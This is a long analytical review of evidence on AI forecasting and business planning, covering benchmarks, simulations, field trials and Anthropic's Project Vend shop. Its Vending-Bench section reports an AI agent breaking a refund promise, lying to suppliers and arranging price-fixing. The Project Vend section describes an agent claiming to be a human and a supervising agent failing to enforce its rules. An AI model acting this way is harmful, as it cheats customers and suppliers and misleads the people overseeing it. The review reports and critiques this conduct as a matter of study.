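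The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017. The best models had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, and the institute projected that they would catch up in November 2026. They seem to have done so sooner. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41), combines several models and searches for up-to-date information before it answers.

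The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, and newer models answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that a team would be harder to beat.

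Another problem is that about half the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the current market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the market price and none clearly beat it. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between AI and superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean that both were about as good as the market, and someone planning a second café has no market price to use.

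Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on new questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
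|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won every time, but their latest lead is tiny. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). In spring, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, but that the bots often won by larger margins.

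The two sets of results therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest. "Statistically indistinguishable" doesn't mean equal, and a narrow win for the professionals is compatible with parity. ForecastBench also compares AI with individual human forecasts from 2024, while Metaculus compares it with a current team. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind and now works with an AI forecasting company.

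For Ngo's prediction, the individual scores matter more than the team scores. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring 2026, and four did in summer. With ten people in the contest, some of the leaders were probably lucky, but even by summer AI had not clearly overtaken every individual. At the end of 2025, the most recent Metaculus result was the professionals' biggest win, so the best human forecasters were probably still ahead of AI on general questions, although Gemini had beaten the managers and investors on Kickstarter projects.

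### People and AI together

One might expect a person and an AI to predict better together, because each can correct some of the other's mistakes. When Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, however, the correlation with the money raised was 0.67, lower than Gemini's 0.74. A standard formula explains why. If two forecasters have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the result, and c with each other, then giving them equal weight produces a correlation of about:

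(r₁ + r₂) / √[2(1 + c)]

The investors' rankings correlated with those of the top models at roughly 0.2 to 0.58. With c = 0.58, the formula gives (0.74 + 0.45) / √3.16 ≈ 0.67, the same as the actual result. Adding an investor as good as the best one would have helped only if c had been below about 0.29, that is, if the investor and Gemini had made quite different mistakes.

Combining models helped little. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, which is not a clear improvement, and the three best models together scored only about 0.69. Running the same model ten times made no difference on average, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If the correlation between runs is 0.9, ten runs contain about as much information as 1.1 independent forecasts. Metaculus also found that adding weak forecasters makes the combined forecast worse. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 a team of all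 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

These combinations only average finished predictions. People could do better by talking to an AI while they are making up their minds. In one experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues gave forecasters an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo and found that it improved their accuracy by 24% to 28%. The 991 participants were not elite forecasters, so they had plenty of room to improve.

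In another experiment, by contrast, people who consulted ChatGPT made worse predictions than those who talked to colleagues. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described it in Harvard Business Review in 2025. More than 300 managers and executives predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half then discussed the question with colleagues while the other half consulted ChatGPT, and everyone predicted again. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident.

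Everyone was predicting Nvidia's share price, so the result depended heavily on how those shares happened to perform. If they had soared, the optimists would have been right. But there is other evidence that LLMs make this kind of mistake. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs' forecasts extended recent trends in share prices, although individual shares tend to reverse in the short run. An executive who asks such a model about a rising share is therefore likely to read that it will keep rising. The forecasts were also too optimistic on average, and their ranges were too narrow.

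An AI's advice on forecasts is therefore most useful to people who predict worse than it does and can tell that they do. The executives had no easy way to tell, because ChatGPT's answers can sound just as confident on questions where it predicts badly as on those where it predicts well.

### Predicting the effects of one's own actions

Ranking projects and choosing a plan require different kinds of prediction. If fundraising campaigns with a professional video raised five times as much as those without one, a forecaster who knew this could rank other people's campaigns quite well. But teams with more money may be more likely to have both a video and a good product. In that case, adding a video to a poor product would achieve little. A team deciding whether to make a video needs to know how much difference the video itself would make.

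*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) separates three types of forecast. An ordinary forecast might predict whether a rival will cut its prices. A conditional forecast might predict how much a shop will sell *if* the rival does. A causal forecast might predict how much the price cut itself will change the shop's sales, apart from the effects of whatever led the rival to make it, such as falling demand in the whole town. Planning relies mostly on causal forecasts, but nearly all the results above come from ordinary ones.

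About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected it to improve gradually. They wouldn't guess whether it was better than the average smart person.

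Causal forecasts are hard to test because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. The institute addresses this by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the results. In one early trial reported in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 forecast the changed game much less accurately when it was told about the change than when it wasn't. A dummy condition that changed nothing left its accuracy about the same, so the question's phrasing probably didn't cause the drop. This was only a pilot, and there are newer models now, but an AI with this weakness could predict a market well and still misjudge how its own plan would affect that market.

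Success is harder to predict when it depends on how well people carry out a plan. Backers decide how much a Kickstarter project raises, but the result of a merger depends partly on whether managers can get two groups of employees to work together. Csaszar and colleagues say their tournament didn't cover such decisions or those where competitors respond, though both are important. A company with many shops could run a small test of its own by asking an AI and its best managers how much a price cut would raise sales, then cutting prices in a random half of the shops to see whose prediction was closer.

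## Running a simulated business

In most forecasting tests, forecasters predict events they can't influence. In a business simulation, players see the results of their decisions and have to deal with them in the next round. A company that spends too much on advertising in March may not be able to pay for a better product in June.

Researchers can also use a simulation to compare planners over the hundreds of ventures that a fair test needs. They run far fewer, because one long attempt by a leading model can cost more than $200. With only three attempts per model, luck still matters a lot. A model that goes bankrupt 30% of the time has a 34% chance of surviving all three.

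The main weakness of simulations is that the designer decides which strategies work. If the program makes a new technology succeed in year six, players who invested in it early look wise, although many real technologies never succeed. If the program has no courts, players can break the law without penalty. The designer also chooses how to score the result, which can change who wins.

### MBA students and a battery company

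*Back Bay Battery* is a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player runs a battery maker for eight simulated years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of the revenue, and a new type, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two.

Around year four, foreign competition pushes prices down, and sales of the established batteries fall whatever the player does. Supercapacitors can make up for the lost sales, but only after several years of research on the features customers care about most. Waiting until sales fall leaves too little time for that research, but a player who moves all the money into supercapacitors at once will run out of cash. The best results usually come from making the old batteries more cheaply while investing modestly in supercapacitors from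 the start.

Allen and McDonald tried the simulation on 34 LLMs. They asked six of the models how to win, and four gave detailed and consistent advice, which showed prior knowledge of the simulation. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its technologies and its customers, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six gave useful information about the disguised version. For each simulated year, a program gave the model the information that students see, and the model replied with 14 numbers and an explanation of its strategy.

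Scores improved steadily at first. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored well below the average of the 249 MBA students, but several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat it, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 then scored below the students, although they were better than the older models on most other benchmarks. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on the new technology because it would take too long and didn't suit the current market. These tests ran in August and December 2025, just before the deadline for Ngo's prediction.

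Even the successful models only beat the *average* student, which is a low bar. The students' total profits averaged $62 million, and the published standard error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million, so the best students must have done far better than the average.

### What counts as winning

The simulation has no official winner, so Allen and McDonald made a score from three results: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year (which they left out of total revenue to avoid counting it twice). They rescaled each result so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the three.

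Two of these three results, total revenue and supercapacitor revenue in the final year, reward growth, and they had a correlation of 0.76 across the LLMs' runs. Profit had a correlation of only 0.20 with final-year supercapacitor revenue, so a player who concentrates on profit may do well on just a third of the score. This roughly describes GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made relatively high profits but sold few supercapacitors.

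A made-up example shows how much the weights can matter.

| Player | Profit | Revenue | Supercapacitors | Score with equal weights | Score with 60% on profit and 20% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The right weights depend on what the owner wants. If she plans to close the company after eight years, only profit matters. If she wants to keep it or sell it, supercapacitor revenue also matters a lot, because it helps predict the company's later earnings. A company that neglected supercapacitors usually ends up weaker than it started, even if it made plenty of money.

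The models were asked only for the year's decisions and weren't told which kind of owner they were working for. The students got no stated goal either, but they were taking a course on how new technologies displace old ones, which was a strong hint.

Allen and McDonald tested whether the newer models had misunderstood the goal by telling them to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, and still did worse than the best older models had done without these instructions, so the unclear goal doesn't explain all of their poor results. The older models did much worse with the new instructions because they spent too much on supercapacitors and made losses.

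Losses matter because the simulation can "fire" the player, for example after three straight years of losses or if sales in any year are only half of what the player forecast. A fired player earns nothing in the remaining years, which is partly why the newer models had low revenue.

When the researchers switched firing off, GPT-5.2 came first and the previous winner, o3-mini, did noticeably worse. o3-mini had often succeeded by setting cautious prices that kept it from being fired, while investing very little in supercapacitors. The firing rule therefore helped decide which model looked like the best strategist. GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits and sold few supercapacitors, so the finding that they favoured the existing business is more reliable than the exact ranking. In March 2026 the project's results page, *BBB Benchmark*, described a "recent regression by the latest state-of-the-art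 models", but GPT-5.2's win suggests that this is too broad.

### Preparing for bad times

An earlier experiment also had a virtual board that could fire the player. In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues described in Harvard Business Review how GPT-4o and 344 students and bank executives had played a simulation of the American car industry. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but the board fired the model sooner than it fired the best students. GPT-4o had set the company up for steady growth and coped badly when the pandemic hit car sales. It is now obsolete, but some newer models have had similar trouble with downturns.

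Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, tested 11 models on a simulation called EnterpriseArena. The player is the chief financial officer of a consumer lending company. The company starts with $15 million in cash, and the player has to keep it going for 11 years. Each month, the player must choose between closing the books to get an accurate picture of the company's finances, trying to raise money, and doing nothing. Money takes one to six months to arrive and is harder to raise when the economy is weak. If the company's cash falls below zero, the simulation ends with a score of zero.

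Two finance professionals with at least 8 and 14 years of experience also played. The table compares them with the five highest-scoring models and GPT-5.4.

| Player | Runs survived | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 100% | $152.2 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $78.8 million |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $29.2 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $26.1 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $20.0 million |
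| Llama 3 8B | 20% | $16.1 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $0 |

These results are from early 2026. The only models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The other eight were open models that anyone can download.

Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. The professionals had raised a lot of money while it was easy, in the first 20 months, and had more than $150 million in reserve. They closed the books in 94% of months and tried to raise money in only 3%.

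GPT-5.4 looked at the company's situation at the start, then did nothing in 99% of months until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger relative of the best model, kept forecasting the company's cash but never closed the books, so its forecasts relied on poor information. It also put off raising money until the company was nearly broke. A very short plan, such as "raise money while it's easy and check the books every month", might have saved both companies. Such a plan is easy to write, but the models failed to keep checking whether they needed to act.

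Han and colleagues conclude that larger models don't reliably do better, but they ran most models only five times. The small Qwen model survived four of five runs and the large one survived one. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time. Gemini seems to have had only two runs, since a 50% survival rate is impossible with five. The professionals' survival is also weak evidence, because an agent that survives 80% of the time would survive twice in a row 64% of the time.

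The professionals did score much higher than the small Qwen model, but the formula affects how we should read this:

score = 5 × revenue in the final year + remaining cash − $5,000 for each request for information

This formula counts investors' money as part of the company's value and ignores outstanding debt. The professionals raised $207.1 million and ended with $136.7 million in cash, which is 90% of their score. They raised $114.7 million more than Qwen3.5-9B, which raised $92.4 million, but scored only $73.4 million higher. They were clearly better at keeping the company funded, but the score doesn't show that they built a better business. Players had little room to do that because they don't control the company's products or prices.

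The two professionals who played may also have had an unfair advantage. Two experts with the same amounts of experience had checked the simulation for realism beforehand. If they were the same people, they already knew things about the simulation that the models had to find out.

### A startup and a simple rule

Researchers at Princeton University built CEO-Bench, which covers many more decisions. An agent runs a fictional software company called NovaMind for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, improves the product and negotiates with large customers. The company goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. Otherwise, the score is the cash left at the end.

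The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* explains why running the simulated business is hard. The company, NovaMind, pays its costs at once, but the benefits may take weeks to arrive. The agent can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales. The 26 customer groups have different budgets and expectations. Competitors also keep improving their products, which makes customers expect more from NovaMind.

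In the first results, from 2026, only three of fourteen models had a run that ended with more than the initial $1 million. Claude Fable 5 reached $47.2 million, Claude Opus 4.8 reached $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 reached $21.3 million. The researchers also wrote a simple program that followed a fixed rule without using an LLM. It made $15.8 million, more than any of the other eleven models.

In newer results from the same researchers, again only three models ended above $1 million, this time Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The fixed rule now beat all of them. Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, about a quarter of its earlier result. The ranking of the leading models and the rule had changed within months, even though the company and the task were basically the same.

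The rule is a good example of a short plan that works. Under it, the company charges fixed prices, serves only one group of customers, and spends $6,000 a day improving the product for them and $750 a day on advertising. It stops this spending if cash falls to $100,000. Once a week it adjusts its computing capacity to match recent use. It does no market research and ignores competitors.

But the comparison is unfair to the models. The researchers tried 24 versions of the rule and kept the best, while each model had three attempts. They chose the rule using the same random events that the models faced, so it may have suited those events unusually well. The program was also given the kind of advertising that worked best for its customers, whereas the models had to discover this from sales data. In the first set of results, most models put less of their advertising money into the best of the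 five channels than the 20% expected from choosing at random.

The success of a rule written with hindsight shows that the models could have earned much more without a brilliant strategy. Most would have done better by choosing one promising group of customers and steadily improving the product for them. A person might not have been able to write that rule on the first day, though.

The researchers also made a rough estimate that a company could earn about $2.2 billion, but no player has come close. The estimate assumes, for example, that the company can win over and keep all 26 groups of customers.

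The Decoder and the researchers mostly report each model's best run, which can hide a lot of risk. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs, so it averaged about $7.1 million. Opus 4.8 averaged less than $10 million because only its best run ended above $1 million. For someone with only one company, the average and the chance of bankruptcy matter more than the best of three runs.

Scoring only cash also leaves out the company's value as a business. In its $27.8 million run, Opus 4.8 lost all its customers partway through, cut spending and held on to the money. GPT-5.5 kept its customers throughout its best run and ended with $6.5 million less, but a buyer might well have paid more for its company. Under *Back Bay Battery*'s scoring, which includes revenue from the new technology, GPT-5.5 would have received some credit for this.

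### What the better agents did

The more successful agents on CEO-Bench analysed their data in sophisticated ways. Opus 4.8 wrote its own simulation of the company's customers to predict how much cash the company would have under good and bad conditions. GPT-5.5 searched through old negotiations to work out what large customers would pay. Both models forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than most others. That cash depended on their own decisions, so forecasting it is closer to what planning requires than predicting how other people's projects will turn out.

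Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also used the word "if" more often in their notes, usually to describe what they would do if something happened. This fits the idea that contingent plans help, but counting a word is a crude measure. A stronger model may write more about possible problems but manage the company better for other reasons. Researchers could test whether the plans help by asking the same model to write them in only half of its runs.

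Claude Opus 4.7 was much more cautious. It survived all three runs in the first set of results, but it mostly responded to setbacks by cutting costs, and its best run ended with only $390,000. GPT-5 behaved similarly in *Back Bay Battery*, where it protected the existing business and neglected the new one. In both simulations, a company has to accept temporary losses to grow. For example, Fable 5's best run in the newer results fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before the investments began to pay off.

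Changing conditions caused much of the difficulty. When the Princeton researchers removed the competitors from the simulation, the task became much easier. A model that finds a good price in the first month may do well while customers want the same things, but it may lose those customers if it doesn't notice a rival's better product.

The software used to run a model also affected its results. The researchers normally used a very simple program that let the model run commands and keep notes. When they used the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex instead, the same models acted less often and earned less. The researchers suspect this happened because the assistants' built-in instructions are meant for programming. A poor result may therefore be partly due to the software that carries out the model's decisions.

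Another simulated startup, YC-Bench, adds the problem of managing staff. The agent accepts jobs from clients and assigns them to employees with different skills. It has to learn what each employee is good at while the company is paying them, so a wrong guess costs money but also tells the agent more about that employee's skills.

### How much could a person earn from a vending machine?

Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simpler business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock for a vending machine, sets prices, pays a daily fee and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

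Epoch AI reports that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 a year, and concludes that even the best models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled human could. Claude Fable 5, for example, started with $500 and ended with about $5,700 on average, or 9% of the human figure. But the $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate, not a player's score. Andon Labs built the simulation and knows how it works, while a new player would have to spend time and money finding out which products sell and which suppliers are honest.

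In 2025, Andon Labs measured only one person's score on the original Vending-Bench. That person played for about five hours and ended with $844, including the value of unsold stock, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218. Later models, however, are far behind a hypothetical expert in a harder version of the game.

Neither comparison shows whether AI can beat the best human. The person who played had only one attempt and had never used the simulation before, so a good shopkeeper with some practice might have earned much more. To find out, several experienced shopkeepers could play Vending-Bench 2 a few times, with the same tools and information as the agents.

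Averages also hid some strange behaviour in the original version. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then noticed that it was still paying the daily $2 fee. It concluded that this was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. A sensible plan for buying and selling drinks is of little use to an agent that can lose track of events like this.

### Profits from lies and price-fixing

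Some agents have made money in ways that would get a real business into trouble. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that, on Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. It also lied to suppliers to get better prices. In a version where several agents run competing machines, it persuaded the others to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It averaged about $8,000, a record at the time.

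Dishonesty may work better in this simulation than in reality. Other LLMs play the suppliers, and the Princeton researchers worry that these LLMs can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would believe. Their CEO-Bench avoids this by using fixed rules to decide how customers respond. It also gives the company a reputation, so bad service to one group of customers can put off others.

Whether a dishonest plan can be a good one depends on which consequences we count in its expected result. Suppose fixing prices adds $2,000 to a shop's profit for the year but carries a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine. The expected fine is $5,000, so price fixing lowers the plan's expected profit by $3,000. In a simulation without fines, it would raise profit by $2,000.

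The owner may also care about more than money, since many people don't want to run a business that cheats its customers. For them, a plan in which the AI secretly keeps the refunds is bad even if nobody finds out. A dishonest owner might be happy with it, but the customers would still lose their money.

If the AI cheats and the human player doesn't, the AI may earn more without planning any better. The human might also cheat, since it is only a game. Researchers should set the same limits for both and check the records of each run for violations. They could also calculate how much of each player's profit came from lies or price-fixing and report the score without that profit.

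### Testing the plan separately

In all these simulations, the same AI or person both chooses a strategy and carries it out. This makes them more realistic but a poor test of Ngo's prediction, which was only about writing plans. GPT-5.4 might have written an excellent plan for the lending company if asked, and still have done nothing 99% of the time.

A better test could use plans like CEO-Bench's fixed rule, which a program carries out exactly, so the results don't depend on anyone's attention or persistence. Researchers could give an AI and several experienced founders the same information and a few practice runs, then ask each to write a rule, including what to do if sales fall or a competitor improves its product. A program could run each rule through hundreds of new simulated markets cheaply because it wouldn't need to call an LLM. If the AI and each founder wrote rules for a restaurant,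 a factory and a software company, the results would show whether the AI's average score is higher than any one founder's.

Such a test would also need current models. The newest models in the CEO-Bench results described here are Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. *Back Bay Battery* shows why we can't assume the newer models would do better.

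## Plans carried out in the real world

A simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of. In a real shop, the fridge breaks, an employee keeps arriving late, and customers find new ways to get things for free. Some researchers have given business owners advice from an AI, while others have let AI agents run a business. Giving advice is closer to what Ngo predicted, because the AI only has to supply the plan.

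### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half could use WhatsApp to ask a GPT-4-based adviser any question, and it replied with three to five suggestions. The researchers had told it what kind of firm it would be advising, so that it would suggest, for example, joining an informal savings group instead of looking for venture capital. The other half received business training guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

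The typical owner was 26 years old and had been in business for a year. The businesses included poultry farms, fast-food joints and internet cafés, and most made between $15 and $340 a month. Over the following two months, the researchers asked the owners about revenue and profits four times and combined the answers into one score.

On average, access to the adviser raised this score by 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). But the effects on stronger and weaker businesses went in opposite directions.

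| Business before the trial | Effect in standard deviations | Approximate change in revenue or profit | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 | −8% | 0.007 |
| Above the median | +0.19 | +15% | 0.07 |

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones, whose results varied more. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports the harm as nearly 10%. The harm was a surprise because AI had helped the weakest workers most in earlier experiments with narrower tasks, such as writing press releases.

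Otis and colleagues have proposed two explanations. In February 2024, they thought struggling owners had asked about harder problems. One owner wrote that a shop was going bankrupt because of low demand, while another had a thriving cereal shop and wanted to expand. Even an excellent adviser might not be able to save the first shop.

They later dropped this explanation because a fuller analysis found no clear difference in the questions. A program used to predict from the questions whether an owner's business was strong or weak was right only 49% of the time. The advice was also similar, but stronger and weaker owners followed different suggestions from the roughly 24 that each received on average. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and those with it were 12 percentage points more likely to do so. Stronger owners more often made changes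 that suited their particular business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

Generic advice, such as to cut prices, could do harm. A shopkeeper who buys soap for 80 shillings a bar and sells it for 100 makes a profit of 20 shillings per bar. If she cuts the price to 90, she makes only 10 and has to sell twice as many bars to earn the same profit.

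This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and they had already drawn a different conclusion from the same trial. Stronger owners may also have had more money to spend on good suggestions. In either case, the same advice helped some owners more than others, as we should expect if the quality of a plan depends on who carries it out.

The adviser also left the hardest part of planning to the owners, who had to decide which suggestions to follow from a list of 24. A good consultant would ask the soap seller about her costs before mentioning discounts, and might then recommend only one change.

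The trial doesn't show whether human advisers would have done better, because it compared the AI with guides that people ignored. Otis and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which in-person training raised profits by about 10% on average. The AI's average effect, if real, would be worth 3% to 4%, but the AI cost only a few dollars per person, while training usually costs hundreds. Human training might also help strong businesses and harm weak ones, but most studies of it didn't check. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School there is some evidence that adding human coaches can help.

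It is also unclear how many owners were already using AI. The February 2024 version reports that a third used ChatGPT at least weekly before the trial, but the later article says 80% had never used any such tool. If the first figure is right, part of the control group was getting AI advice too, and the trial may have underestimated the effects.

### Trials with newer models

GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models might give better advice or ask better questions. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a large trial that used newer models but tested the effect of teaching firms how to use AI. All 515 fast-growing startups in the trial got access to leading AI models and technical training. The treatment group also learned from case studies how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

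The treatment group found 44% more uses for AI, especially in strategy and product development. They were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, although their demand for workers didn't change.

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Gains concentrated like this can nearly double the average even if most firms gain nothing. For example, if 10 of 100 startups with equal revenue began earning ten times as much and the other 90 stayed the same, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high. One startup in the trial went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* The startup had built a system that sorted requests, checked that they met the rules and priced bids,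 without hiring any technical staff.

Since both groups had the same AI, the trial can't show whether AI plans are better than human ones. It does suggest that access to a good model isn't enough. The startups could have asked their AI how to reorganise their work, but many apparently needed examples from other firms before they looked for changes in the right places.

Trials closer to the Kenyan one have yet to report results. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* describes a randomised trial of AI mentors for entrepreneurs that began in October 2025 and runs until the end of 2027. Innovations for Poverty Action plans to give small business owners six months' access to a chatbot that answers spoken questions in Kiswahili. Some will get only the chatbot, and others will also get lessons on credit and on using mobile phones for business, so the trial may show whether training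 helps people use the advice.

### Research ideas before and after the work

The Kenyan owners could choose which of the AI's suggestions to follow. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out entire AI plans and compared the results with those of human plans. The plans were for research on language models, not for businesses, but no business study has compared AI and human plans this directly.

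In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from humans. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They spent an average of 103 hours doing the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code. Neither group was told whether the ideas came from humans or the AI.

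The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers predicted how effective each idea would be. Their predictions were about right on average for the human ideas, but far too optimistic for the AI ideas. After the experiments, the overall score of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas (p = 0.004).

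The human ideas scored higher overall in the end, but this could be luck. With only 43 projects, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.175). It looks significant if we count all 181 reviews separately, but each project had four or five reviews, so they aren't independent evidence. The study is much stronger evidence that the AI's original lead was misleading than that the human ideas were better.

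Differences in execution probably don't explain much of the drop. Although the researchers with AI ideas spent 19 fewer hours on them, on average, reviewers thought both groups followed their ideas equally faithfully and gave their code the same average score.

This also matters for the blind ratings of business plans, where judges see only the text. GPT-3.5's small lead over startup founders could have vanished or reversed if someone had carried out the plans. In Si and colleagues' study, the scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases.

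But the rules also made the plans less useful than they would normally be. The researchers could adjust details such as the dataset, but not the main method, even if the first experiments showed that it wouldn't work. An idea that fails as written can still be a good starting point for someone free to revise it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model. In Jaffe and Sherburn's newer comparison, planners could learn from each experiment before choosing the next, and Opus 5.5 used computing time better than the best experts. We don't know whether the gap that Si and colleagues found still exists for current models.

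### A shop in Anthropic's office

When an agent runs a business itself, it can fail for at least three reasons: the plan is bad, the agent doesn't follow a good plan, or the people who arranged the test made the job unusually hard. Project Vend had examples of all three.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money and that Claudius didn't take up an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online. Employees also talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for much less than they had cost. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

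These were mostly failures of execution, since even the simplest business plan would include charging more for things than they cost. The set-up also contributed, because many customers were trying to make the agent misbehave and the agent couldn't always see what it had paid for its stock.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost.

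Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures. When someone asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, but these were more realistic. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

The procedure was a short plan that people had written after watching the agent fail, so part of the improvement came from human planning. We can't tell how much, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions bit by bit while employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic could have separated these causes by running the old model with the new tools in one shop and the new model with the old tools in another.

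Adding an AI manager was less successful. Anthropic created a second agent, called Seymour Cash, to set targets and keep Claudius under control. Its rules were sensible, requiring its approval for every financial decision and a margin of at least 50% on every sale, but it didn't enforce them. It approved about eight out of nine requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Seymour Cash used the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it was poorly suited to catching Claudius's mistakes.

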